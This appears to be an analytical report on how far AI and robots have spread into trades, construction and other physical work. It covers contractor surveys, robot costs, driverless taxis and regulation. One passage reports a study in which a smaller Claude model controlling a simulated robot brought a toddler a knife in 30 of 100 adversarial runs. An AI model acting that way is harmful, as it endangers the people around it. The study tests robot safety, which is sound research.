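Official exposure categories also suggest that AI has reached the office more than the building site. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts 45 of 47 construction occupations in its low or moderate categories for AI exposure, according to *AI's Impact on Residential Construction Is Smaller Than You Might Think* (2026) from NAHB, the US home builders' association. The two with high exposure are construction managers and building inspectors, who do a lot of planning and documentation. NAHB has an interest in telling recruits that the trades are safe from AI, but the government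 set the categories.

### What contractors say, and who is asking

Many surveys of contractors come from companies that sell them software. ServiceTitan paid for the survey in its *State of AI* report, and the research firm Thrive Analytics ran it in October and November 2025. ServiceTitan (2026) published another survey, of residential contractors, in April. Houzz, an online platform for builders and designers, ran the British survey reported in DIY Week's *Houzz releases inaugural 2026 UK State of AI in Construction and Design* (2026).

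Industry bodies have run other surveys. The Federation of Master Builders (FMB) and the Chartered Institute of Building (CIOB) survey small and medium-sized British builders every six months, and CIOB's *Builders embrace AI as pressures mount across construction* gives results for the first half of 2026. Both bodies use the survey to press the government to support small firms more. *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026* (Storey, Sawhney and Pitman, 2026) presents a worldwide survey by the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), which wants its members to follow its new standard on AI.

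| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ServiceTitan, late 2025 | 1,032 US contractors in seven trades | 12% had built AI into their processes; 34% were experimenting |
| ServiceTitan, April 2026 | 1,000 residential contractors | About 25% used AI |
| DIY Week, on Houzz | Over 145 UK construction and design professionals | 46% used AI |
| CIOB, with the FMB | Small and medium-sized UK builders | 57% used AI more than a year earlier; 22% did not use it |
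| Storey and colleagues | 1,883 construction professionals worldwide | 39% were piloting AI; 19% used it regularly; about 4% used it widely |

The 57% figure for British builders measures a change in use, so it would include a builder who went from one chatbot question a month to two. Up to 78% of the builders used AI at all. That seems high, because only 61% of information and communication businesses did in the British government's telephone survey, and small builders are unlikely to be ahead of software companies. The FMB and CIOB contacted builders by email for the previous round, which drew 493 responses according to The Construction Index's *Half of builders see jobs delayed by staff shortages* (2026). If they did the same in 2026, builders who are comfortable with computers were probably more likely to reply.

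ServiceTitan's two surveys also differ, with 46% of contractors using AI in the first and about 25% in the second. The first included commercial contractors, who were more likely than residential ones to be experimenting with AI (40% against 29%), but that explains only part of the difference. The first report is also inconsistent, since it classes 54% of contractors as watching from the sidelines or seeing no relevance in AI, yet says only 35% had never used it. As in the Census Bureau's survey, some owners may not count occasional use.

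The survey results are more consistent on what contractors use AI for. Of the British builders who used it, 80% used it for office tasks and 42% for quotes, estimates and tenders. A third used it in site operations, safety and quality management, a category that can include writing a safety plan at a desk. Among the 469 AI users in ServiceTitan's survey, the most common uses were administration (59%) and marketing and sales (51%). Thirty-nine percent used it in operations, but that category includes scheduling and managing vans as well as work on site.

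### Do contractors gain anything?

Of the 469 AI users in ServiceTitan's survey, 62% said AI had made them more efficient or productive, but only 36% reported lower costs and 18% higher profits. ServiceTitan says that almost two-thirds gained efficiency and saved at least three hours a week. If a company of ten full-time people saves three hours a week in total, that is less than 1% of their working time.

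Larger construction companies report a similar gap between using AI and benefiting from it. Kahua, which sells project-management software, found that most construction companies used general-purpose AI but only 8% of respondents got significant value from their investment, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Investor Outlook* (2026). Kahua has a commercial interest in this finding, because its chief executive argues that AI works better inside construction software, which Kahua sells, than as a separate tool. ServiceTitan (2026) surveyed more than 1,000 leaders of commercial contractors and found that 38% reported a measurable effect on their business, up from 17% in 2025. The two results are compatible, because a measurable effect can still be small.

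*AI reshapes construction teams more often than it cuts jobs* (Loria, 2026) reports on a survey by Berkeley Research Group (BRG), a consultancy that advises companies on AI investments. More than two-thirds of the North American respondents had invested at least $250,000 in AI over two years, but only 15% had fully integrated it. Because of AI, 18% had added staff in some areas and 11% had cut staff. BRG's *Construction Firms Are Investing Millions in AI* (2026) calls the return on this spending unclear.

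ServiceTitan reports more impressive figures for its own customers. Companies that adopted its AI dispatching tool earned 7% more revenue per day in the 180 days after they started using it than in the 180 days before. But the two periods fall in different seasons, so an air-conditioning company that started in April would be comparing its summer with its winter. An Oklahoma company that uses AI to match technicians to jobs increased its average installation bill from $8,500 to $18,500. It may have sold larger systems or sent its best salespeople to the richest customers. Either would raise revenue without helping anyone install equipment faster.

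None of these figures compares contractors who used AI with similar contractors who did not. *‘Not being used to reduce labour’* (Quirke, 2026) reports a forecast by the builder Suffolk Construction and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI can cut a project's cost by 17% to 20% and its duration by 22% to 25%. That is an estimate of what is possible, and it makes no such comparison either. When RICS asked its UK construction respondents how much they expected AI to raise productivity over the next year, the most common answer was "not sure".

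Better evidence would not be hard to collect. A software supplier could switch on its dispatching tool for a random half of the customers who ask for it, then compare the two groups' completed jobs per technician hour over a full year. It could also count call-backs to check whether technicians were rushing.

An older trial tested AI advice on small firms, though not on trades in particular. Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4 business mentor on WhatsApp and the rest an ordinary business guide. Over five months the mentor had no clear effect on average revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. If contractors are similar, the success stories of a supplier's best customers are a poor guide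 to what a struggling plumber would gain. However, the model is now several generations old, and it could only give advice, not answer the phone or send invoices.

### When every plumber is already busy

Saving time in the office lets a company do more jobs only if its workers have time for them. Suppose the company's seven plumbers can each make four visits a day, for a total of 140 in a five-day week. The company books only 125 because it misses calls in the evening. A voice agent that brought in 30 more bookings a week would fill the 15 empty slots and raise the number of visits by 12%. If the plumbers were already making 140 visits, the same agent would only lengthen the waiting list. The owner could still earn more by choosing better-paid jobs or raising prices, but the number of visits would stay the same.

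Many firms are closer to the second case. In the first half of 2026, skills shortages affected 68% of the British builders, and 47% reported job delays. Construction Management's *Nearly half of builders report job delays amid worsening skills drought* says that one in five had cancelled jobs in the previous six months because they lacked skilled workers.

Demand can also limit how much work builders do. Among the British builders, the share reporting fewer enquiries in early 2026 was 10 percentage points higher than the share reporting more, and workloads also fell. A builder who is short of work could gain by using AI to answer enquiries faster, at least until competitors do the same.

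AI can also save skilled workers' time directly. A plumber who works alone also does the invoices, so an hour less paperwork leaves an hour for repairs or rest. Better diagnosis could help larger firms. Suppose one repair in four needs a second visit because the plumber did not bring the right part. The company's 140 weekly visits then complete 112 repairs. If diagnosis from customers' photographs prevented half of those second visits, the same number of visits would complete about 124 repairs, or 11% more, even if the plumbers did the pipework no faster. The speed-up calculation for the plumber's week did not include this gain because it treated the amount of physical work as fixed. These numbers are invented, but a company could calculate its own from its job records.

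### Buildings without records

A coding agent can open every file in a program and run the program to see what happens. A plumber often has no drawing of the pipes, or has one that is out of date because of a previous owner's repairs. Pipes also differ from house to house, so what a plumber learns in one helps only partly in the next. AI could suggest where a pipe probably runs, but someone may still have to open the wall to check.

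Much of the skill in these trades is not written down, so language models, which learn mainly from text, learn little of it. An experienced electrician may recognise a failing motor by its sound, and a plumber can feel when a fitting is about to strip its thread. A photograph does not capture sound or feel, and a customer describing a noise over the phone may leave out the detail that matters.

Storey and colleagues provide some evidence that poor records slow adoption even in office work, which doesn't depend on robots. RICS also surveyed 1,265 people in commercial property. In both that sector and construction, 39% of organisations were piloting AI, but 29% of commercial property organisations used it regularly, compared with 19% in construction. In commercial property, one owner may keep data on the same buildings for years, while in construction many firms produce the data to different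 standards and start again with every project. Storey and colleagues also point out that property software had AI features earlier, so better records may not account for the whole difference.

Small firms have less time to sort out such problems. In ServiceTitan's survey, 51% of the largest companies used AI, compared with 36% of smaller ones. The most common obstacles were a lack of training or skilled staff and difficulty connecting AI to existing systems, each cited by 44%. Only 18% cited resistance from employees. Among users, 59% relied on AI features in software they already had, and 8% used custom tools. A supplier can therefore bring AI to thousands of plumbers by updating one product, though the update won't supply the missing drawings.

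Even larger firms have not settled how to manage the risks. Contractor's *Construction AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and Cybersecurity Controls* (2026) reports that a survey of 125 US construction executives found widespread use of AI but gaps in written policies, contract protections and staff training. The survey was run by Jones Walker, a law firm that could profit from drafting the missing policies and contract terms. One of the RICS respondents worried that newly qualified colleagues, who have had the least time to learn to recognise wrong answers, were "blindly trusting" AI.

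### Robots on building sites

Some building sites use robots, but each kind handles a small part of the job. Dusty Robotics makes a wheeled machine that prints a building's full-size plan on the concrete floor, so workers can see where the walls and pipes should go. Hilti's Jaibot drills holes in ceilings at positions taken from a digital model. Canvas developed a machine that coats and sands the joints between sheets of drywall (plasterboard) after people have hung them. Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot can walk around a site taking photographs and scans, which managers compare with the plans.

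These machines suit large new buildings, which are a little more like factories because they have long stretches of similar floor, ceiling or wall and an up-to-date digital plan. Even there, people have to bring the robot to the right floor, clear its path and do the work before and after, such as fitting a pipe once a robot has printed its position. In an occupied house, with furniture in the way and no digital plan, setting up the printing robot would take longer than marking the floor with a pencil.

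Contractors' use of site robots more than doubled in 2026, according to Contractor (2026), which cites a report by the industry research company BuiltWorlds. But use may have started from a very low level, and a contractor may count as a user after using one robot on one project. *The quiet AI revolution in construction is happening in the paperwork* (Garner, 2026) argues that discussion has focused on robot bricklayers and drones while the real change has been in paperwork. Garner works for Gleeds, a consultancy that mostly produces paperwork, which may bias this view, but contractors' answers about where they use AI support the paper's claim.

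## What robots can do and what they cost

The robots on building sites print, drill or sand, and people do the rest of the work. The roboticist Hans Moravec described the general pattern in 1988, when computers could already play draughts as well as an adult but engineers struggled to give them the sight and movement of a one-year-old. The usual explanation for Moravec's paradox is that animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined those skills so far that we barely notice using them. Abstract reasoning is recent and takes conscious effort, so we wrongly assume it is harder.

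In 2026, ten years after a computer program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, robots still could not assemble flat-pack furniture. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) describes the closest attempt, in which a robot at Berkeley held one type of plank in position while a person drove all the screws.

### Touch, training data and reliability

Rivière and Denain, who write for the research group Epoch AI, graded robots on 14 tasks in February 2026. Robots had reached full commercial use in only two of them: picking mixed items in a warehouse and inspecting things underwater. Two more, food delivery and carrying people around large buildings, were in limited pilots. The other ten, including cooking, cleaning a kitchen and connecting cables inside a computer, had not got beyond the laboratory or small trials.

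Robots are better at moving around than at handling objects, largely because moving around requires less precision. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Handling also involves forces that a camera cannot detect. One company's robot can turn a key in a lock, but it takes about five times as long as a person, and it averaged 52% success across a set of similarly difficult tasks. Soft materials are also difficult because they change shape when a robot touches them. The same company reports 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans.

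Training data for robots is also scarce. Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but no comparable record exists of physical skills, such as how hard to grip a wet pipe. Robot companies therefore have to collect most of their data themselves, for example by having people operate robots by remote control. Video of people doing chores may help. Palihapitiya (2026) reports in *Physical AI* that the robot maker Figure tested its robot in 30 unfamiliar homes, and that adding such video to the training data raised the share of tasks it fully completed from 9% to 56%. These are the company's own figures, and even with the video, the robot failed to fully complete 44% of its tasks.

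How reliable a robot needs to be depends on what happens when it fails. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse picking robots succeed more than 99% of the time, perhaps 99.9%, and a robot that gets stuck can call a person. A robot that helped patients out of bed 20 times a day with a 99.9% success rate would fail about once every 50 days, and a failure might break a patient's hip.

Better general-purpose models do not automatically make robots safe around people. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on everyday situations, first in text and then controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text. In the simulations they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 out of 100 runs. These results show that a model's good behaviour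 in text is poor evidence that it will control a robot safely. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home.

### Three-quarters of physical work, mostly in special settings

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) is the broadest attempt to measure how much work existing robots could do. It covers about 19,000 tasks in some 900 US occupations. Anthropic had Claude judge whether a robot could do each physical task and, if so, how orderly the surroundings would have to be. It then weighted the tasks by working time and by the number of people in each occupation.

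| Where robots can do the task today | Typical setting | Share of all US working time |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | None | 12% |
| Only where the setting is built for robots | Factory assembly line | 23% |
| Also in an orderly human workplace | Warehouse | 10% |
| Also in an unstructured setting | City street | 1% |
| All physical work | | 46% |

The middle three rows add up to 34% of working time. Dividing that by the 46% of working time spent on physical work gives the study's headline result, that robots can do 74% of physical work. Two-thirds of that depends on building the workplace around the robot. A factory owner can do this, but a plumber cannot rebuild a customer's bathroom to suit a robot. A plumber's surroundings are closest to the fourth row, which covers about 2% of physical work.

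Driving and warehouse jobs score high, while nursing and general repair score low. Anthropic finds that robots can do little nursing or repair work even in highly controlled surroundings. Both the setting and the skills required make these jobs hard for robots, and rebuilding the workplace would not solve the skills problem.

Language models and robots mostly apply to different tasks. Together they could do or help with about 80% of work, measured by time. Physical tasks that robots cannot do make up at most 12 percentage points of the remaining 20, so at least 8 points must be non-physical work that language models don't help with. Anthropic describes much of what remains as highly interpersonal.

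Robots' skills have improved slowly. Of the physical work still beyond them, they have mastered only about 2% a year. At that rate, it would take about 34 years to halve the 12% in the table's first row.

### Cheaper than a person for 0.3% of the work

Robots are often a very expensive way to do the tasks they are capable of. Anthropic estimated what a company would pay each year for a robot to do as much work as a person. The estimate includes buying and installing the machine, maintenance, electricity and human supervision, according to *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* (中村, 2026), a Japanese article on the study. On this measure, robots are cheaper than people for 0.3% of work, which is less than a hundredth of the work they can do.

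Packing is one of the few jobs that robots do more cheaply than people. Robots can do 97% of a packer's tasks, according to 최 (2026), *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, a Korean news report on the study. That leaves little for a person to do, and because the work repeats all day in one place, an employer can spread the robot's cost over many boxes.

Factories have used welding robots for decades, and welding the joint is relatively cheap to automate. But a welder also moves large parts into position, climbs ladders and inspects the finished joint. Automating those tasks as well would cost about five times as much as employing the welder.

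Restaurant dishwashing shows how a robot's speed affects whether it saves money. Dishwashing machines took over the easiest part of the job long ago, but someone still has to load them. Figure's humanoid costs about $130,000, and Rivière and Denain describe it loading plates, bowls and glasses about 40% more slowly than a person. If it lasts five years and works 2,000 hours a year, the restaurant pays $26,000 a year for the equivalent of 1,200 hours of human work, or about $22 an hour, before maintenance or supervision. If a human dishwasher earns $17 an hour, the restaurant loses money, and it still needs someone to load small cutlery, which the robot can't handle. Using the robot for 4,000 hours a year would halve the hourly cost, but few restaurants produce a steady stream of dirty plates for 11 hours every day.

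### What a 3% price fall does in forty years

Robot prices have fallen by about 3% a year. If they keep falling at that rate for 40 years, they will be about 30% of today's level (0.97⁴⁰). Anthropic expects robots to become cheaper than people for 10% of work at that point.

| Robot price compared with today | Years needed at 3% a year | Share of work for which robots are cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.3% |
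| 80% | 7 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 40 | 10% |

An initial 20% price cut adds only half a percentage point, because most tasks are far from the break-even point. The welding job costs five times as much with a robot as with a human, so the price would need to fall by 80%, which would take 53 years at this pace.

In Anthropic's fastest scenario, which Palihapitiya describes, costs fall up to four times as fast and robots reach the 10% mark around 2040. To reach 30% of today's cost by then, costs must fall by an average of a little over 8% a year.

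These results rest on estimates that could be substantially wrong. Claude judged the tasks, the time they take, the robots' abilities and the costs, and it sometimes inferred what a robot could do from examples of similar work. A model that has read a great deal about welding arms may give too little weight to other parts of a job, such as climbing a ladder. The table also shows that if Anthropic has overestimated today's costs by a quarter, the true share is 0.8% instead of 0.3%. Even so, the error would have to be far larger for robots to be close to competitive for most physical work.

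The forecast is less certain than the estimate for today because it holds wages and the content of jobs fixed, as 中村 points out. If wages rose by 1% a year relative to other prices while robots kept getting 3% cheaper, employers would reach the same cost ratio in about 30 years instead of 40. Employers can also redesign jobs to suit simpler robots. For example, a shipyard would not need a robot that climbs if it brought every part to the welding robot at waist height.

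Over the past 50 years, wages and employment in jobs that score high on robot exposure have declined relative to other jobs, which supports the ratings. But many of these were factory jobs that also faced competition from imports, so robots may not have caused all of the decline.

### Could general-purpose robots break the trend?

Investors are betting that the old price trend no longer applies. Engineers usually have to fit an industrial arm to one job and start again when the job changes. A robot that learned new work from a few demonstrations would save much of that cost, and a factory could build one design in large numbers. Robotics start-ups raised a record $33 billion in the first half of 2026. In October Elon Musk told investors that Tesla had begun early production on a line designed for a million humanoids a year. Palihapitiya, himself an investor, calculates that such a line would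 match the world's 2025 sales of full-size humanoids in less than three days, which implies sales of fewer than about 8,200 that year.

Some technical evidence supports the investors. Every leading company working on the hardest handling tasks now starts with a broadly trained model and adapts it, as language-model companies do. The Toyota Research Institute found that robots trained this way matched or beat robots trained for a single task on nearly everything it tested. Bhamidipaty and colleagues say that OpenAI's Astra, a general model not built for robots, has beaten specialised robot models at handling objects.

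General models also speed up the programming side of robotics. In August 2025, Anthropic asked staff with no robotics background to get a robot dog to perform a series of tasks. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) reported in *Project Fetch* that Claude Opus 4.7 had done everything the people had managed, without help and about 20 times faster than the quickest team. An earlier model had got stuck trying to connect to the robot. However, much of this work is software, and a robot dog has no hands. Ilie and colleagues say that language models are far from having solved robotics.

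Past forecasts about robots are a reason for caution. A Wall Street analyst told *Time* in 1983 that a real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister predicted a robot in every Korean household by 2020. Today's optimists could still be right, because forecasters badly underestimated language models and robots now run on some of the same technology. But somebody has to build, deliver and maintain every robot, whereas a new language model reaches a million programmers on the day of its release.

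### Why estimates run from $2 to $40 an hour

Published estimates of a robot's hourly cost differ by a factor of 20. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026) compares figures from the consultancy Roland Berger, the bank JPMorgan and reports on early industrial use. The robot maker Agility has published a cost model for its next humanoid in a filing ahead of its stock-market listing.

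| Estimate | Cost per robot-hour | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Roland Berger | $2 | Power, software, network and routine maintenance, but not the robot |
| JPMorgan | $10 to $12 | One robot-hour, though the bank thinks two humanoids now do the work of one person |
| Early deployments | Over $35 | Few working hours and a lot of human supervision |
| Agility, one shift a day | $40 | $400,000 over five years, 2,000 hours a year |
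| Agility, two shifts a day | $20 | The same, 4,000 hours a year |

The $2 figure is like quoting the price of a taxi ride as the cost of the petrol. JPMorgan's $10 to $12 becomes $20 to $24 once a company has to run two robots to replace one worker. Most of the remaining differences come from how many hours the robot works and how fast:

cost per hour of human work replaced = yearly cost / (hours worked × speed relative to a person).

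Agility's robot costs $80,000 a year, and the company compares it with a worker who costs $30 an hour in total. If the robot works as fast as a person, it becomes cheaper once it works about 2,700 hours a year. At half that speed, it would have to work more than 5,300 hours, or nearly 15 hours a day all year.

Rivière and Denain argue that slowness matters less than it seems because a robot can work 20 hours a day. That is reasonable for household chores like laundry, which can usually take all afternoon without causing problems. In a business, whether slowness matters depends on the robot's price. A robot that costs as much as Agility's and works at a quarter of human speed, 20 hours a day all year, would do the equivalent of 1,825 hours of human work, almost one full-time job. Each of those 1,825 hours would cost $44.

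Robots for home repair are even less economical by this calculation. A plumber's robot would spend much of the day in a van, where it would cost just as much and bring in no revenue.

### Robots at work in 2026

Factories have far more robots than anywhere else. A record 5 million were operating in factories in 2025, 9% more than a year before, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a release from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year. China accounted for 354,000 of them, or 59%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Nearly three-quarters of the robots installed in China went to makers of electronics, cars, metal goods and machinery.

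Most of these machines repeat a programmed movement, such as welding the same joint on thousands of car frames, and could do so without any recent advance in AI. Growth in their numbers is therefore weak evidence that AI is spreading into physical work. Service robots, which work outside manufacturing, are more relevant. IFR's *Weltweiter Absatz professioneller Service-Roboter steigt um 24 Prozent* reports that sales of professional service robots grew by 24%, more than twice as fast as factory installations. But some of the most profitable service robots do not replace anyone. Intuitive sold about $10 billion worth of surgical robots and related products and services in 2025, and a surgeon controls every movement of the robots' instruments.

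Amazon has more than a million robots in its warehouses, most of which have little autonomy. One of the more capable, an arm called Vulcan, picks mixed goods from shelves and stows them at close to human speed, adjusting its grip for a book or a bag of sweets. It stands in an area that people don't enter and signals for help when it can't handle an item. Vulcan works because Amazon controls the shelves, the lighting and each item's route. Even so, Palihapitiya reports that Amazon says its next generation of robotic warehouse needs 30% more people in some roles.

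Humanoid robots have done very little paid work. Agility's Digit robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, including a Toyota plant in Canada. That is about what 33 full-time employees work in a year, and the robots may have done less per hour. In 2025, Agility had net sales of $1.78 million and an operating loss of $140.2 million. One customer has placed orders worth $300 million, but the orders depend on Agility reaching agreed milestones.

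Figure said in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into welding fixtures at a BMW factory in South Carolina, working about 1,250 hours over about eleven months. That is about 72 parts an hour, a respectable pace, but the robots did only one task, and the factory already had conventional robots to do the welding.

*Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt et al., 2026) summarises a discussion among engineers about why so many successful robot demonstrations fail to become products. A robot that worked in a demonstration can fail elsewhere because the lighting changes, a sensor sits at a slightly different angle, or people behave unexpectedly. A model trained on sharp simulated images can fail because the real camera has a lower resolution. The engineers recommend treating readiness for deployment as a separate milestone from a working prototype.

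### Driverless taxis

One physical service, driving passengers through city traffic, has passed that milestone. Autor and colleagues still considered such driving beyond computers in 2003. By February 2026 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas with nobody in the driver's seat. Each of its roughly 3,000 cars made about 19 trips a day. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. These services automate the driver's work on a scale that no humanoid robot has approached.

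The safety record is good so far. Waymo's own researchers compared its cars' crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, driven up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same areas. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The first figure is imprecise because serious crashes are rare. The data also provide little evidence about deaths, since American drivers have only a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles. The cars still make some mistakes that few people would make repeatedly. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses.

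Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020. Waymo raised $5.6 billion in 2024 and another $16 billion in February 2026. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on a rival, Cruise, before it stopped funding the service in December 2024. Few companies could spend that much to develop a robot plumber, and any that did would have to expect a market as large as the one for taxis.

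Before its cars drive themselves in a new area, Waymo surveys the area with sensors and builds a detailed three-dimensional map of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. The car then mainly has to detect whatever has changed or is moving. This makes the street a little more like a factory, where a robot's surroundings are largely known in advance. Waymo can use one map for thousands of trips, whereas a map of the pipes in one house might be used for a single repair.

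Remote workers still help Waymo's cars when the software can't determine what to do. The worker answers a question or suggests a path, and the car does the driving. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 such workers were on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars. This keeps labor costs low as long as the cars don't all need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. The cars could handle dark signals but often requested confirmation first, and so many requests arrived together that some cars stopped and blocked the road.

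Permission to operate has depended on local politics as well as the technology. A company that wants to run driverless taxis in California needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to put the cars on the road and another from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. In August 2023 the commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although city officials objected that the cars had obstructed fire crews. That October, a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented what happened. Waymo kept its permits and continued to grow.

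New York has been stricter than Phoenix, where Waymo's cars can operate without a human driver. In August 2025 New York City let Waymo test a handful of cars, but only with a trained person behind the wheel. The state's governor proposed allowing paid driverless services outside the city, then withdrew the plan in February 2026.

### Why driving came before nursing and repair

Driverless taxis show that companies can automate a job that is physical, unpredictable and dangerous to bystanders. But driving avoids most of what makes other physical work difficult for robots. A car has to avoid touching the things around it, whereas a nurse has to touch the patient with the right force and adjust when the patient flinches. A car can also only steer, accelerate and brake, while a hand has more than twenty joints and works with hundreds of different tools and materials.

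Driving is also almost all of a taxi driver's job, so a machine that can drive replaces nearly all of the paid hours, apart from tasks such as helping with luggage. A robot that learned one nursing task, such as changing a dressing, would leave most of the nurse's work undone, and the hospital would be paying for both the robot and the nurse. A robot taxi can also work most of the day and night, which spreads its cost over many hours.

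Data for driving is plentiful too. Any car with cameras can record how a person drives without slowing them down, and steering skills learned in a simulator transfer fairly well to the road. Roads have painted lanes, standard signs and a written code that everyone is supposed to know, though Li and colleagues point out that a safe driver must sometimes break it, for instance by crossing a double yellow line to avoid a hazard. Plumbing also has a code, but whoever last worked on the pipes behind a wall may not have followed it.

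When a self-driving car meets a situation it can't handle, it can usually slow down and stop. This is not always safe, as the San Francisco power cut showed, but it gives engineers a tolerable response to many situations they did not foresee. A robot that stops halfway through lifting a patient, or with a water pipe open, creates an emergency.

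## How licensing, regulation and liability slow deployment

A robot that could lift patients safely and cheaply would still have to satisfy several kinds of law before a nursing home could rely on it. So would a good deal of AI software. Laws determine who may do certain jobs, which products companies may sell, what insurers pay for, and who has to pay when someone gets hurt. Satisfying one rule does not help with the others, so a clinic can buy a device that regulators have cleared and still lose money on it because no insurer pays for its use.

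In the United States, the rules for the two example companies and a nursing home look roughly like this:

| | Plumbing company | Nursing home | Software company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may do the work | In most states, a licensed plumber or someone a licensed plumber supervises | Licensed nurses do or supervise much of it; some states set minimum staffing | Anyone |
| Which products it may use | Pipes, fittings and boilers that meet the building code | Medical devices that regulators have cleared | Almost any |
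| Who pays for the work | The customer | Often a government programme, at rates it sets | The customer |
| Who pays for harm | The company, usually through its insurer | The home, its staff or a device's maker | Often the customer, because the contract limits what the company owes |

### Jobs that need a licensed person

Licensing laws slow AI only where it could otherwise do the job, so they make little difference to what AI does at the plumbing company today. A voice agent can book a visit and a model can draft a quote without a licence, and no robot could do the repair even if the state didn't require one.

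Talking therapy is such a case, because the work is conversation. In August 2025 Illinois restricted the use of AI in therapy, partly in response to news reports of chatbots giving clients harmful advice (Silverboard and Santana, 2025, *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, only a licensed professional may provide therapy or offer it to the public. The professional may use AI to schedule appointments, process insurance claims and keep records, including therapy notes. The client must agree in writing before AI records or transcribes a session.

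The professional may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect their emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. The definition of therapeutic communication includes reassurance, so an AI message comforting a client about a bad week is probably illegal, though an appointment reminder is legal. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000.

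Illinois law allows therapists to use AI for paperwork but not for treatment. Plumbers also use AI for paperwork but not for repairs, because it can't do the physical work. When usage records show that AI is used mostly for paperwork in healthcare, we can't tell from them whether the obstacle to other uses is legal or physical.

Staffing rules can prevent an employer from cutting costs even where AI is allowed to help. California requires at least one nurse for every five patients on general medical and surgical wards, so a ward with 30 patients needs six nurses. If AI took over a fifth of their work, five nurses could do the rest, but the hospital would still have to employ six. Patients might get more attention, but the hospital's wage bill would stay the same. A rule that a doctor must sign every report has a similar effect in radiology.

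### Getting a product cleared

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell, including software that diagnoses or treats. Its list contained 1,614 AI devices in September 2026, according to Mesko, in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Companies had brought them to market by three routes:

| Route | What it is for | AI devices |
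|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Products substantially equivalent to one already on the market | 1,553 |
| De Novo | New kinds of product with low to moderate risk | 40 |
| Premarket approval | High-risk products, often after clinical trials | 21 |

The 510(k) route usually requires no new clinical trial, which makes it much easier to sell the tenth program that reads mammograms than the first program of a new kind. None of the 1,614 AI devices uses a large language model or any other generative AI. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, or 76%. A study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* found few devices in many specialties that treat large numbers of patients. Radiology's lead is more likely due to digital images and answers that doctors can check than to device law alone, which applies to all of these specialties.

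Hospitals nevertheless use language models widely because the FDA regulates only some healthcare AI as medical devices, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. Federal law exempts administrative software and also some software that advises clinicians, if they can review the basis for its advice themselves. Companies therefore have a reason to design a product that assists a doctor rather than one that treats a patient alone, even if the underlying model is the same.

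An FDA discussion paper proposes testing a generative AI system's competence on benchmarks and then confirming the results in clinical use, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*. Comments were due by 19 October 2026. A chatbot is harder to test than a program that looks for one disease in one kind of scan, because patients may ask it any question, in any wording, and leave out something important.

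Factory safety depends heavily on emergency stops that cut a machine's power, but a two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto someone. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires an independent body to assess certain safety functions that rely on machine-learning systems able to change their own behavior. Building codes can also slow companies that try to avoid on-site work by building in factories. A factory that makes complete bathrooms, for example, may have to satisfy different plumbing rules in each place it sells them.

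The EU's AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" AI, but most of them do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems used in fields such as employment and education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It did so partly because companies first needed technical standards and guidelines, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The postponed requirements cannot have directly caused today's differences between sectors, although a company may hesitate to launch a product that it would have to redesign in 2028. The requirements also cover a lot of office work, such as screening job applications.

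### Insurers that pay for people's time

American health insurers pay for most outpatient care according to billing codes, many of which describe a clinician's work. AI that replaces the clinician may not fit any of them. In 2018 the FDA authorised the first AI system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. A billing code for such systems took effect in 2021, and Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, set a national price for 2022. Clinics therefore waited nearly four years after the authorisation for a standard payment.

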